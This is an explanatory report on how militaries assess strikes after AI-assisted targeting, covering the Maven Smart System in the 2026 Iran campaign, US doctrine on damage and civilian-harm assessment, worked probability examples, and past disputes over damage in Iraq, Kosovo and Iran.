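# Post-strike assessment in AI-assisted warfare: how outcomes are checked and what is lost when they are not

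## What post-strike assessment is and where AI enters targeting

Post-strike assessment is the work a military does after an attack to find out what its weapons hit, whom they harmed, and whether the target was what the attacker believed it to be. In an air campaign, this usually starts with an analyst comparing a new drone or satellite image of the site with an older one. The analyst can often tell from the images that a building has collapsed, but not who was inside, or whether the building was the command post in the strike order or a house that somebody had mislabeled. A military with good records of what it destroyed can therefore still know very little about whom it killed.

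Armed forces now use artificial intelligence to find, sort and rank targets, and they can strike many more of them in a day than they could a decade ago. Larry Lewis, who advised the US State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, thinks the risk depends less on whether a human or a machine makes the decision than on "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards" (quoted in O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

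### Damage, harm and identity

Anyone checking a strike has to find out whether the weapon damaged the target, whether it harmed anyone else, and whether the attacker had identified the target correctly.

Damage to the target, the accuracy of the identification and harm to people can vary independently. Suppose a missile flattens a warehouse at night that staff had listed as a rocket store. The target is completely destroyed, and if nobody was inside, the strike may have harmed no one. If the warehouse held flour, the identification was wrong even though the weapon worked perfectly. Or suppose the warehouse did hold rockets, but the missile hit the apartment block next door. Then the identification was right, but the target was undamaged and the harm was severe. The word "success" in a strike log covers only the damage.

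Militaries have established names for the first two inquiries. Battle damage assessment estimates the physical and functional damage to a target and to the larger system it belongs to. Collateral damage assessment determines what collateral damage occurred in a strike, and a civilian harm assessment is a military's inquiry into whether the strike killed or injured civilians. The third inquiry has no equally settled name, but it can be called an identity check, since it establishes after the strike whether the person or object hit matched the description in the targeting record.

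### The targeting cycle

The United States military treats assessment as the last stage of a loop. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, in *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), their doctrine for joint targeting, divide the loop into six phases:

1. The commander sets objectives and guidance, including which kinds of target come first, what criteria identify them, and who may validate them.
2. Staff develop and prioritize targets. They study an adversary's system, such as its fuel supply, work down from the system to individual sites and even to parts of a site, and rank the results.
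3. Analysts match capabilities to targets. They work out which weapon would produce the desired effect, and they make the collateral damage estimate, which is a forecast of harm to civilians and civilian objects.
4. The commander decides and assigns forces.
5. Units plan their missions in detail and carry them out.
6. Staff assess the results, which then inform the next round.

The phases overlap in practice, and much of the work starts long before a war. Each regional command keeps a target database, the authoritative record of sites in its area and their use, and staff are supposed to update the underlying intelligence continuously. An error in that record can enter the process at phase 2 and affect every later phase.

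The 2018 edition renamed the sixth phase from "assessment" to "combat assessment." The phase has four parts: battle damage assessment, collateral damage assessment, munitions effectiveness assessment (whether the weapon performed as planned) and a recommendation on whether to attack again. The Joint Chiefs describe its purpose as assessing the effectiveness of the first five phases. Most of the parts help the attacker learn whether the attack worked, one concerns harm to civilians, and none is specifically about whether staff identified the target correctly.

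The six phases take too long for some targets. The Joint Chiefs distinguish deliberate targeting, for targets that staff already know about and can plan for, from dynamic targeting, for those that appear or become important too late for the current plan, usually within the 24-hour period already under way. The typical case is a missile launcher that drives out of a tunnel. For such targets the military runs a compressed sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Operators detect something that may be a target, establish where and what it is, keep it in view, choose a weapon and obtain approval, and strike. "Assess" here means only that someone confirms the hit and makes a first estimate of the damage. A fuller assessment can follow, but someone has to request it and find a sensor and an analyst to do it.

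The American campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026, had more than 13,000 targets, of which more than 4,000, or roughly three in ten, were dynamic. These figures come from General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, as reported in the Free Press Journal's *US Hits Over 13,000 Targets, 13 American Troops Killed In Iran War*.

### Verification before a strike, assessment after it

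Verification and assessment are easy to confuse because both involve people checking a target. In verification, staff check before the weapon is released whether the evidence supports treating the object as a military target, and whether it still does. Assessment comes after the strike and can use evidence that did not exist before, such as wreckage, secondary explosions, hospital lists and neighbors' accounts.

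A reviewer who verifies a target often works from the same records that produced the nomination. If those records list a building as barracks but it has since become a school, the reviewer can follow every step correctly and still approve the strike. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites a preliminary military assessment that US intelligence maps apparently had this fault at Minab, where an American missile hit an elementary school on the first day of the Iran war. In Lewis's experience, civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged," and he warned O'Connor that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors.

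Assessment comes too late to help anyone in the strike it examines, but it can inform later strikes. A collateral damage estimate is made before a strike and a collateral damage assessment after it, so a command that adds up its estimates and publishes the total as a civilian toll is publishing a prediction.

### What the software does

AI enters this cycle mainly through classifiers and decision support systems. A classifier is a model that assigns people or objects to categories, such as militant or civilian, launcher or truck. Some use images, and others use records about people, as did Lavender, the Israeli system that marked individuals in Gaza as suspected militants. A decision support system is the wider software around such models. It gathers data and proposes or ranks targets for people to decide on.

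The best-documented American example is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The most detailed public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. It draws on Palantir documents, public demonstrations and interviews, so it is better evidence of what the system can do than of how officers used it in wartime.

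The system first brings data together. The version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and people in industry told CSIS that the number has grown considerably since. The sources include satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Analysts once had to consult these on separate machines or sometimes on printouts. Maven puts them on one map. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, has said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it.

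Computer-vision models then mark possible targets in the imagery with a yellow box. Once a user selects one, a separate algorithm uses time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, came later. Klare describes a combined system in which commanders can request lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and have the software rank the targets by strategic importance.

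In this design, human analysts validate the labels that the models produce, and a human user chooses the target, picks the weapon, orders the strike and can then watch the effects on a live feed. A Central Command spokesman told Manson (2026, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*) that AI handled the initial screening of data, which left analysts free for verification and higher-level work. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the command, promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (Vestnik Kavkaza, *US hits over 5,500 targets in Iran*).

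It is harder to establish how much thought goes into each of those decisions. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up targeting without losing analytical rigor. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review a target. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on September 16 argued that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control. The Royal United Services Institute in London takes the most defensible position in *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, which concludes that the degree of human oversight in Iran remains unclear.

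### Precision and false positives

Two terms describe how a classifier goes wrong. A false positive is a person or object that it wrongly flags as a target. Precision is the share of those it flags who really belong in the flagged category. (A "precision weapon" is something else: a weapon that lands where the operator aims it, whatever happens to be there.)

In an invented example, a classifier examines images of 1,000 vehicles, 50 of which are missile launchers. It flags 60 vehicles, of which 45 are launchers and 15 are ordinary trucks. The 15 trucks are false positives, and the precision is 45 out of 60, or 75 percent. The classifier also misses five launchers, which matters to the commander but does not affect precision.

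Precision depends on how common launchers are in an area as well as on the model. If the same classifier is used in a district with only 10 launchers among 1,000 vehicles, and its error rates stay the same, it will flag nine launchers and about 16 trucks, and its precision will drop to 36 percent. High precision in testing, or in last month's fighting, may not hold in a new area.

A false positive is at first only a mark on a screen, and it does no harm if an analyst looks at the yellow box, sees a truck and discards it. Errors that survive review can lead to strikes on the wrong vehicles. If the military strikes all 60 vehicles and nobody examines the wreckage, the log will list 60 targets destroyed, and no one in the command will know about the split between 45 and 15.

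### The scale of targeting in Iran

American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. Manson reported the figure within days, and Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* (2026) attributes it to Central Command. CSIS calls it a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The command had prepared for this pace. Lyngaas recounts in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that General Michael Kurilla, Cooper's predecessor, said the command had built a system to strike over a thousand targets every 24 hours "with the capacity to do even more."

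*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary by Brian Hudson, puts the campaign's total at 13,500 strikes and says Maven supported almost all of them. The total is doubtful because Hudson links it to a Reuters report dated March 20, and the official count was still lower in April. It was 12,300 on April 1, according to Quick News Africa's *U.S. military says it struck more than 12,300 targets in Iran* (2026), and "13,000+" on April 6, according to CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). Strikes and targets are also different units, since one target can take several strikes, and press accounts often confuse the two.

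The figure with solid official backing is more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, used it when he described Maven's part in the campaign. He credited Maven with supporting strike missions across the whole battle space, which is a weaker claim than saying the software nominated all 13,000 targets. The figure also doesn't cover the whole war, because the United States formally ended the operation but kept striking Iran under other names, according to Anews' *US airmen faced 1,200 alert conditions during Operation Epic Fury* (2026).

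Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 340 a day. This is consistent with Al-Monitor (2026), which cites CSIS for a pace of 300 to 500 a day after the campaign's first three weeks.

If a military carries out more strikes but doesn't assess more of them, the share it checks falls. Suppose a command can properly assess 50 strikes a day (an invented figure). If it hits 100 targets a day, roughly the earlier ceiling that the tenfold comparison implies, it checks half of them. At 340 a day, the Iran pace, it checks about 15 percent, and on a day with 1,000 targets it checks 5 percent. After 38 days at the Iran pace, about 11,000 targets would have had no proper assessment.

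The share of strikes that are assessed would hold steady if assessment sped up as much as targeting did. Targeting has become much more efficient. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. RUSI lists post-strike assessment among the tasks that AI tools now support, but AI does not help equally with all three inquiries. Klare describes Maven taking in damage assessment reports and producing new target lists within minutes, which speeds up the next strike but does not show who died in the last one. Learning that usually requires a longer look at the site or an account from someone who was there, and a drone that stays to watch a ruined building is unavailable to search for the next launcher.

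Part of the imbalance comes from what militaries order. Feldstein thinks they deploy these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm in their AI tools, "so they don't get them."

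## Judging whether a strike damaged its target

The Joint Chiefs of Staff set out the United States military's detailed method for judging damage in an instruction titled *Methodology for Combat Assessment* (CJCSI 3162.02A, July 16, 2021). This edition appears to be current. The Joint Chiefs' online library still listed it after adding a directive dated February 12, 2026. The Joint Targeting School's *Combat Assessment Course Syllabus* (2026) also bases a five-day course for military staff on "CJCSI 3162," though it does not specify the edition.

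The method depends on someone seeing the target after the strike. When no one does, the Joint Chiefs allow staff to infer the damage from the weapon's known performance, a substitute called estimated damage assessment.

### Preparing to assess

Assessment starts before the strike, when planners decide what would count as success. An analyst given the objective "stop the depot from delivering fuel for 14 days" knows what to look for and when to look again, whereas the objective "hit the fuel depot" can be called a success as soon as a bomb lands there.

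Analysts then list indicators, which are signs they could observe if the strike had worked. For a fuel depot, these might be a collapsed pump house, burned pipework, or tanker trucks that no longer turn up. The Joint Targeting School teaches the indicators separately for each kind of target, including bunkers, power stations, bridges and ships.

Staff also have to request surveillance in advance. A sensor must be over the site after the strike, and ideally shortly before it, because an analyst needs a recent picture of a building's roof to tell a new hole from an old one. Staff usually have time to arrange this for a deliberate strike. In dynamic targeting, the crew may have found the target only minutes earlier, so the only "before" picture may be the one their own sensor took on the way in.

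### Physical damage, function and recovery time

After a strike, an analyst first assesses physical damage, meaning which parts of the target the weapon broke and how badly. The analyst rates it on a scale from no damage to destroyed. Early reports often rely on one source, such as video from the aircraft that dropped the bomb.

Functional damage is the loss of a target's ability to operate, and it can be much larger or smaller than the physical damage. A bomb can bring down a power station's office block without interrupting the electricity supply, while a few fragments through a transformer can cut the supply and leave the station looking almost untouched from above. Analysts therefore concentrate on a target's critical elements, the parts it needs to operate.

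They also estimate how long the enemy will need to restore the function. Suppose a strike damages three critical elements of a fuel depot, which need 3, 10 and 30 days to repair, and crews work on all of them at once. If the depot can deliver fuel only when all three elements work, the slowest repair decides the matter:

recovery time = max(3, 10, 30) = 30 days

If any one of the elements can partly restore deliveries, as three separate loading racks could, the fastest repair decides when some fuel starts to flow again:

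time to partial recovery = min(3, 10, 30) = 3 days

Many real targets combine the two arrangements. If the depot needs its control room (3 days) and either of two pumps (10 and 30 days), it can restart after max(3, min(10, 30)) = 10 days. This assumes that repairs happen at the same time. If a single crew repairs one thing at a time, a depot that needs all three elements would be out of action for 43 days. The same photographs can therefore support estimates of 3, 10, 30 or 43 days, depending on what the analyst knows about how the depot works and who is available to repair it.

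The last step is to assess the wider target system, such as an army's fuel supply. Destroying a depot may stop an army that has no others but hardly affect one that has six more. This assessment requires information about many sites, and about reserves and substitutes that images of the bombed site may not show.

Two other parts of combat assessment, munitions effectiveness assessment and the re-attack recommendation, use much of the same evidence. Munitions effectiveness assessment establishes whether the weapon's guidance, fuze and warhead worked as planned. It matters most when a strike fails. If a bunker survived because the bomb exploded on its roof, planners need to change the fuze setting, but if the concrete was thicker than they thought, they need a different bomb. The re-attack recommendation depends largely on the target's recovery time. An analyst who finds that a depot will be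 out of action for 30 days, when the commander needed only 14, has no reason to recommend another strike.

### Confidence levels and kinds of evidence

Analysts attach a confidence level to their findings. "Confirmed" means a probability of 95 percent or more, "probable" means 50 to 94 percent, and "possible" means less than 50 percent.

The middle band, "probably destroyed," is very wide, which causes errors when staff add findings together. Suppose they list 100 tanks as "probably destroyed." If the analysts judge probabilities well, between 50 and 94 of those tanks are destroyed. If a briefing slide then lists all 100 as destroyed, the total is 6 to 50 tanks too high, even though no analyst has made a mistake.

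Satellite and drone imagery is good evidence of surface damage, including craters, scorched ground and fallen roofs, but much weaker evidence of damage inside a building or underground. Video from the weapon or the aircraft shows where the weapon was heading and what the target looked like in the last seconds before impact. But a camera in the weapon's nose stops at impact, and smoke and dust often hide the result from the aircraft, so video is better evidence that the weapon hit than of the damage it caused.

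Intercepted signals can show directly whether a target still works. But if an air-defense radar stops transmitting just after a missile arrives, the missile may have broken it, or its crew may have switched it off to avoid attracting another one. Human sources can supply details that sensors can't, such as which machine in a basement no longer runs and when spare parts are due. They are often slow, though, and some repeat secondhand information or have reasons to mislead.

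Because each kind of evidence has a different weakness, combining them can raise confidence quickly. Suppose the drone video leaves an analyst at even odds that the radar is out of action. An image then shows damage that is four times as likely if the radar is broken as if it still works, which raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80 percent. If the radar's silence is also five times as likely when it is broken, the odds rise to 20 to 1, or about 95 percent, and the assessment moves from "probable" to "confirmed." The calculation holds only if the pieces of evidence are independent. If the last piece were instead a radio message from a soldier who had seen the same smoke as the drone, it would add very little, and an analyst who treated it as independent would be overconfident.

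### A finding from start to finish

To illustrate the whole procedure, suppose a fuel depot supplies an armored division and the commander wants to stop deliveries for at least 14 days. Before the strike, analysts identify three critical elements, all of which the depot needs: a control room, a pump house and the main valves. They list the signs that would show a loss of function and request a satellite image for the morning after the strike, to compare with one from the previous week.

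Two bombs hit the depot. The aircraft's video shows both explosions, and the morning image shows a collapsed pump house, burned valves and a control room with its windows blown out. The analyst puts the probability of severe damage to the pump house and valves at 95 percent. Repairs should take 3 days for the control room, 10 for the pump house and 30 for the valves, so the estimated recovery time is 30 days.

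An intercepted message then tells the division's drivers to collect fuel elsewhere. This fits with a depot that no longer works, but its staff might have portable pumps or a way around the valves. The analyst judges that, if the damage is as severe as it looks, it has an 80 percent chance of stopping deliveries for the required 14 days. The probability that the damage is that severe and stops deliveries for that long is 0.95 × 0.80, or 76 percent.

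Whether the division will run short depends on its reserves and on a second depot farther away. The analyst estimates a 60 percent chance that it will run short if deliveries from the first depot stop. Given a 76 percent chance that deliveries stop, the chance of both is about 46 percent (0.76 × 0.60).

| What the analyst assessed | Finding | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical damage | Severe damage to pump house and valves | 95% | Confirmed |
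| Function | No deliveries for at least 14 days; estimated recovery in 30 | 76% | Probable |
| Target system | Division short of fuel as a result | 46% | Possible |

The munitions effectiveness assessment records that both bombs worked as planned. The analyst recommends against another strike for now and asks for a new image on day 10 to catch any improvised repairs before the 14 days are up.

Confidence drops with each step because each conclusion depends on the one before it. The commander cares most about the division, but the evidence about it is the weakest. If an official announces the next day that the strike "destroyed the depot and crippled the division," the claim about the depot is roughly right, but the claim about the division is slightly more likely to be false than true.

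### Estimated damage assessment

Sometimes analysts cannot assess a strike from images the next morning because cloud covers the site, the drone has left to look for another launcher, or the command has hit more targets than they can review. In such cases, the Joint Chiefs allow staff to use estimated damage assessment, which does not rely on observation, until better information arrives or when none is coming.

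The estimate uses the kind of data planners already have from choosing the weapon. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, describes software called the JMEM Weaponeering System, which predicts lethal effects and gives a probability of kill. Suppose such a tool gives one bomb an 80 percent chance of disabling a pump house. If two bombs succeed or fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 96 percent.

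On the confidence scale, 96 percent would count as "confirmed," but the instruction requires the label "possible" for an estimate of this kind. The label is best read as a warning that no one has looked at the result. The rule is sensible because the 96 percent assumes that the planners' information is right, including the coordinates and the construction of the pump house. A wrong coordinate would make both bombs miss. If there is a 10 percent chance of that, the probability of success falls to 0.9 × 0.96, or about 86 percent. Running the software again would not reveal the error.

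A commander may still accept the estimate as the final assessment, along with the risk that it is wrong. This can be reasonable for an empty storage shed, because little depends on whether the shed is still standing and the drone is more useful elsewhere. It would be unwise for a missile launcher that could fire the same night. In both cases, the military's record would then list a forecast as a damage finding.

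Relying on estimates also leaves errors in the underlying data uncorrected. Suppose a batch of faulty fuzes has cut the bomb's real success rate from 80 percent to 50 percent. An analyst who looks at the targets will soon notice that too many are still standing. A staff that relies on estimates will keep recording 80 percent, use that figure to choose the number of bombs for the next strike, and have no reason to suspect the fuzes.

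The temptation to use estimates grows with the number of strikes. In a typical exercise at the Joint Targeting School, students get two hours to assess the physical and functional damage to one target and brief the result. At that pace, the roughly 340 targets a day that American forces struck in Iran in 2026 would have required 680 hours of analysis a day, or 85 people on eight-hour shifts. The school's course takes 30 students at a time. Experienced analysts are presumably faster than students, but this calculation leaves out the work of collecting the images. A total such as "13,000 targets" counts the targets struck, so it doesn't show how many damage findings rest on observation and how many on estimates.

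### Disputes over damage in Iraq, Kosovo and Iran

Even when people check a strike's results, they can badly misjudge the damage. Diehl and Sloan point out in *Battle Damage Assessment* that early commanders could watch a battle's effects for themselves because the fighting was confined in space and time. Later commanders have mostly had to rely on reports and pictures of places they couldn't visit.

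In the 1991 Gulf War, General Norman Schwarzkopf, who led US Central Command, required air power to degrade Iraqi armor by at least 50 percent before he would send in ground forces. Masterson writes in *Using Assessment to Achieve Predictive Battlespace Awareness* that the agencies responsible for reporting progress toward that goal held widely varying opinions. According to the law and policy site Just Security, the main disagreement was between Central Command and the CIA. Central Command relied on pilot reports and operational metrics, and estimated that air strikes had eliminated nearly half of Iraq's elite armored divisions before the ground war. CIA analysts studied satellite images and found far less damage. When ground forces advanced, they found many of the tanks still operational.

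This supports the CIA's doubts, though satellite images are also biased. A tank with a small hole in its side and a ruined interior can look intact from orbit, so counts based on images tend to be low, while those based on pilots' claims tend to be high. Neither count directly measured how well the divisions could still fight, which Schwarzkopf needed to know. That depends on crews, fuel and orders as well as tanks. A 50 percent threshold was easy to put in a plan, but it made a major decision depend on a number that his own side couldn't agree on.

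Inspection on the ground can sharply reduce the number of targets counted as destroyed, as it did in the case of the 1999 Kosovo war. NATO pilots believed they had destroyed more than 120 Serbian tanks, and film from their gun cameras seemed to prove it. Months later, according to Just Security, a NATO ground team confirmed hits on 93 tanks, 26 of which were completely destroyed. At most about 78 percent of the claimed tanks were therefore confirmed as hit, and at most about 22 percent as completely destroyed.

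Part of the difference comes from confusing hits with kills. Of the 93 tanks with confirmed hits, 67 were not completely destroyed, and some of those may have been repairable. The ground count may be somewhat low, since an army has months to tow away wrecks before inspectors arrive. Serbian forces also put out decoys, which cause a different kind of error. A pilot whose gun-camera film shows a bomb blowing up a dummy tank is right that the bomb destroyed something but wrong about what it hit.

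The most recent of the three disputes followed American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan in June 2025, and took place in public within two weeks. On the morning of June 22, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that Iran's nuclear ambitions "have been obliterated." ABC News' *'Way too early' to know full damage done to Iran nuclear sites* (2025) reported that General Caine was more careful at the same briefing. Marc Rod of Jewish Insider quoted him as saying that "final battle damage will take some time," although initial assessments showed extensive damage.

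Within days, news organizations reported on a leaked early intelligence assessment that put the setback to Iran's program at only months. Most noted that its conclusions carried "low confidence." In *Effects of US Strikes on Iran Debated as Trump Claims Certain Obliteration* (2025), several experts called low confidence normal for such an early assessment, and Joseph Rodgers of CSIS warned that claiming immediate success was "very precarious." Hegseth and Caine defended the operation again on June 26 without offering a damage assessment, according to National Security Journal's *The U.S. Military Won't Give a 'Battle Damage Assessment'*. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell finally gave an estimate on July 2, saying that the strikes had set the program back by one to two years, and then that it was "probably closer to two" (FDD, *'We're Probably Thinking Closer to 2 Years'*, 2025).

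These statements conflict less directly than the headlines suggested. "Obliterated" describes destruction, while "months" and "two years" estimate how long a whole program, a target system with many parts, would take to recover. The depot arithmetic also applies here. If Iran had to rebuild its largest underground plant before it could enrich uranium again, the slowest repair would determine when enrichment resumed. If it had spare centrifuges and somewhere else to run them, it could restore some enrichment much sooner. Two analysts could therefore agree on the physical damage and still give recovery estimates more than a year apart.

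Analysts could see little at Fordow beyond the craters. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2025) argued that bombs built to explode deep underground leave little visible damage on the surface, and that the leaked assessment must therefore be the work of inexperienced analysts who had misread the images. The technical point is a good one, but it doesn't support the claim that the bombs obliterated the plant, because it implies that images from above can't show what happened inside the mountain.

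Experts consulted by the fact-checking site PolitiFact made a similar point about timing. One, Janda, said there was "no possible way" that President Trump could have had an accurate damage assessment for all the sites when he announced their total obliteration. Janda also thought the assessments might never be certain unless the Iranians revealed something or the facility stayed dormant for years. Estimating recovery time partly means predicting what the other side will decide to do, and if a country hasn't rebuilt after two years, it is hard to tell whether it can't or has chosen not to.

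In Iraq and Kosovo, the higher numbers came from the people who had carried out the strikes. In the Iran case, the boldest claims came from the political leaders who had ordered the strikes, while the chairman of the Joint Chiefs was cautious. We can't estimate how often damage assessments are wrong from three well-known disputes, because assessments that everybody accepts don't become well known. But the disputes do suggest that people with a stake in the result shouldn't do the counting. The targets in these cases were also among the most closely watched in the world, whereas a warehouse far down a day's strike list will get neither a CIA review nor a ground team.

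### Damage to the wrong target

The Joint Chiefs' instruction includes six questions to guide combat assessment. They cover the effects of the strike and any collateral damage, but not whether staff had identified the target correctly.

The training has the same emphasis. The Joint Targeting School's syllabus lists 15 hours of lectures and 15 hours of practical exercises. The exercises cover a hardened structure, a building, a power station, a fuel facility, a bridge or airfield, a set of radars and a complete target system. Collateral damage assessment shares a one-hour lecture with re-attack recommendations. No listed lesson or exercise covers checking whether a target was correctly identified in the targeting record.

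Suppose the invented fuel depot had supplied heating oil to a town and had nothing to do with the armored division. The pump house would still be a ruin, and the depot still couldn't deliver fuel for 30 days. The analyst could fill in those two rows of the table as before, with the same confidence, and both would be true.

Only the finding about the target system would be wrong, and a good analyst might notice. If the division keeps driving as before, it may never have used the depot. But it may also have had larger reserves than expected, switched to the second depot, or repaired the valves. Analysts who assume the record is right will probably consider these other explanations first. Striking a minor building among thousands of targets may have no measurable effect on the enemy, whether or not the record is right.

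Physical evidence can sometimes also show that a target was misidentified. A store full of rockets should produce secondary explosions when a bomb hits it, and if there are none, somebody ought to ask what was inside. The analyst assessing the damage may well have seen on video that there were none, but whether anyone follows up depends on whether the command treats that as part of the job.

The problem is hardest when the target is a person. The syllabus deals with personnel in a half-hour lesson on ground forces and military equipment, and none of its listed exercises covers a strike on an individual. Drone video can clearly show that a missile killed a man getting out of a car, but it usually can't establish whether he was the commander named in the strike order or a cousin who had borrowed the commander's car. To identify him, the attacker needs a body, documents, an intercepted conversation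 or the word of someone who knew him. American officials could use DNA to identify Osama bin Laden in 2011 because troops had entered the house and brought out his body. After an air strike, the attacker often has no one on the ground to collect evidence.

Software that nominates targets adds to the number whose identity someone would have to check, and a damage assessment does not include that check. At Minab, an analyst could have confirmed the damage to the school building without correcting the faulty map entry.

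## Finding out which civilians were harmed

Combat assessment includes one check on harm to people, the collateral damage assessment. The collateral damage estimate can't replace it, because planners make the estimate before the strike, based on the weapon, the surrounding buildings and the number of people they expect to be there. If they believe a house is empty at night, they will estimate zero deaths, and that estimate won't change if the strike kills a family sleeping inside.

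The Joint Chiefs' instruction on combat assessment calls for a collateral damage assessment whether or not planners predicted any harm. A command that followed up only the strikes it expected to cause harm would never discover that its predictions of no harm were wrong. Suppose planners predict harm in 20 strikes and none in another 200, and 12 of the 200 kill civilians. If they follow up only the 20, they will learn whether those forecasts were too high or too low, but they will miss all 12 and keep making the assumptions that led them to predict no harm.

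The instruction has a narrower rule for strikes on individuals, under which staff assess collateral damage only if there are signs that the strike affected someone other than the target. The rule will miss bystanders whom the camera couldn't see, such as a passenger in the back of a car. It will also miss the target himself if he was the wrong man. Suppose a missile kills a farmer driving alone, whom analysts have mistaken for a militant commander. The strike hurts nobody else, so nothing triggers an assessment, and the log records a dead commander. The count of civilian deaths omits the farmer, and if a classifier nominated him, its record won't show the false positive.

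The military can still correct the log later through a civilian harm assessment, but usually someone first has to tell it that the person killed was a civilian.

### From an allegation to a finding

The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* for 2025 describes the American procedure. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) Regional commands are supposed to have teams that collect reports of civilian harm and compare them with military records, including combat assessments.

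Aircrews and ground units can report harm, and so can relatives, journalists, aid groups and people posting on social media. Outsiders seem to do much of the reporting. Of the six reports US Africa Command acted on in 2025, two came from civil society groups through its public website, four from open sources and apparently none from its own forces.

To begin an assessment, the cell needs the date, time and specific location of the incident, and some indication that people may have been hurt and that American forces may have been responsible. Relatives often know the victim's name and the hour of the explosion but cannot tell whose aircraft dropped the bomb. Staff can ask the source for missing details, but the department expects them to do so only where "appropriate and practicable." A command that follows up will therefore find harm that another command would miss from the same report.

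Staff then look for a military operation that matches the report, and have to decide how far from the reported time and place to search. Suppose a woman in Iraq says a bomb hit her house at 1 a.m. on May 4, but the log uses Greenwich time and lists the strike at 10 p.m. on May 3. A reviewer who looks only at entries for May 4 will miss the strike. Searching within three kilometers of the reported location instead of one covers nine times the area, so staff are more likely to find the right strike but will also find more unrelated ones.

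If the reviewers find no matching operation, they may recommend that the command stop there. This outcome shows only that their search found no match in the log, and the woman's house may still be in ruins. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *How the NYT's Pulitzer-Winning Series Exposed Civilian Deaths in the Air War* recounts that New York Times reporters found several towns where the military had never assessed the casualties. In some cases, reviewers had confused the town with a village of a similar name.

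When there is a match, a unit not directly involved in the strike carries out the assessment. Its best evidence is often video from the aircraft. The video can show a child running across a yard but not who is inside a building, and what reviewers see in it depends partly on what they expect. According to GIJN, strike planners often misread everyday objects and movements as weapons or suspicious behavior, and the Times found similar bias among casualty reviewers. Reviewers are more likely to notice a family if they have the hours of footage from before the strike, not just the last few seconds.

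A second look at old footage can change the finding. In early 2020, The Intercept (2020) reported that Africa Command had admitted to only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia, a woman and a child killed near El Buur on April 1, 2018. Civil society groups later gave the command more information about that strike. Its reviewers re-examined the footage with new methods and conducted more interviews. According to the Department of War, the command concluded in 2025 that the strike had also killed a teenage boy. The revised count came seven years after the strike, which was one of the very few that the command had already admitted harmed civilians.

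People on the ground can sometimes correct a finding much faster. After a strike near Jilib, also in Somalia, in February 2020, Africa Command said it had killed one terrorist and, by its assessment, hurt no civilians. The next day, a Somali reporter wrote that the strike had killed his brother-in-law's daughter and injured two of her sisters and their grandmother. Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm from military action, now lists the case as confirmed.

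### Interviews and site visits

Witnesses can say who was in a building, and a visit to the site can turn up weapon fragments, personal belongings and documents. Priyanka Motaparthy of Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute told The Intercept (2020) that investigators who leave out physical evidence risk underestimating the harm or misunderstanding what the weapon hit. Visits also help investigators check who was harmed, since bomb parts in the rubble would distinguish a workshop from a kitchen.

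The best evidence on how often American investigators made such visits is *In Search of Answers* (2020), a study by the institute and the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC). The researchers analyzed 228 reports of military investigations into alleged civilian casualties in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria from 2002 to 2015, and interviewed current and former officers, government officials and people from civil society. According to their account in War on the Rocks, most of the reports came from investigations under Army Regulation 15-6, the army's procedure for formal administrative inquiries.

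Investigators inspected the site in only 16 percent of the cases. According to The Nation's (2024) summary of the study, they interviewed American military witnesses but almost totally ignored civilians, including survivors and relatives. These were relatively formal investigations, so site visits were probably even rarer in the usual short assessments. The files end in 2015, so practice may have changed since.

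Investigations don't seem to have changed much for Yemen. The Department of War acknowledges that three air strikes there in April 2025 killed civilians. The units involved did not visit any of the sites or interview witnesses, which the department says was because the area was contested. By contrast, the department used both interviews and site visits to assess a 2018 ground operation at Al Baghdadi in Iraq, and found that eight civilians were killed and 14 injured.

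Danger is a good reason not to send American investigators into territory held by the Houthis, the armed movement that the strikes targeted, but a weaker reason not to telephone survivors. Because the Houthis might pressure witnesses, investigators would need to compare several accounts, just as they already have to allow for errors in intelligence reports and video.

### The standard of proof and the definition of a civilian

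The military accepts an allegation if it concludes that civilian casualties "more likely than not" resulted from its operations, which means a probability above 50 percent. This is much lower than the 95 percent that analysts need to call damage to a target "confirmed." The department says reviewers should accept an allegation if they have reason to believe that the strike harmed civilians and no stronger reason to believe it didn't. A survivor's credible account should therefore be enough if nothing contradicts it.

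Video that shows no civilians is strong evidence against a survivor's allegation if the strike hit an open field in daylight, but weak evidence if it hit a house at night. Reviewers who treat both as strong evidence will reject many true allegations.

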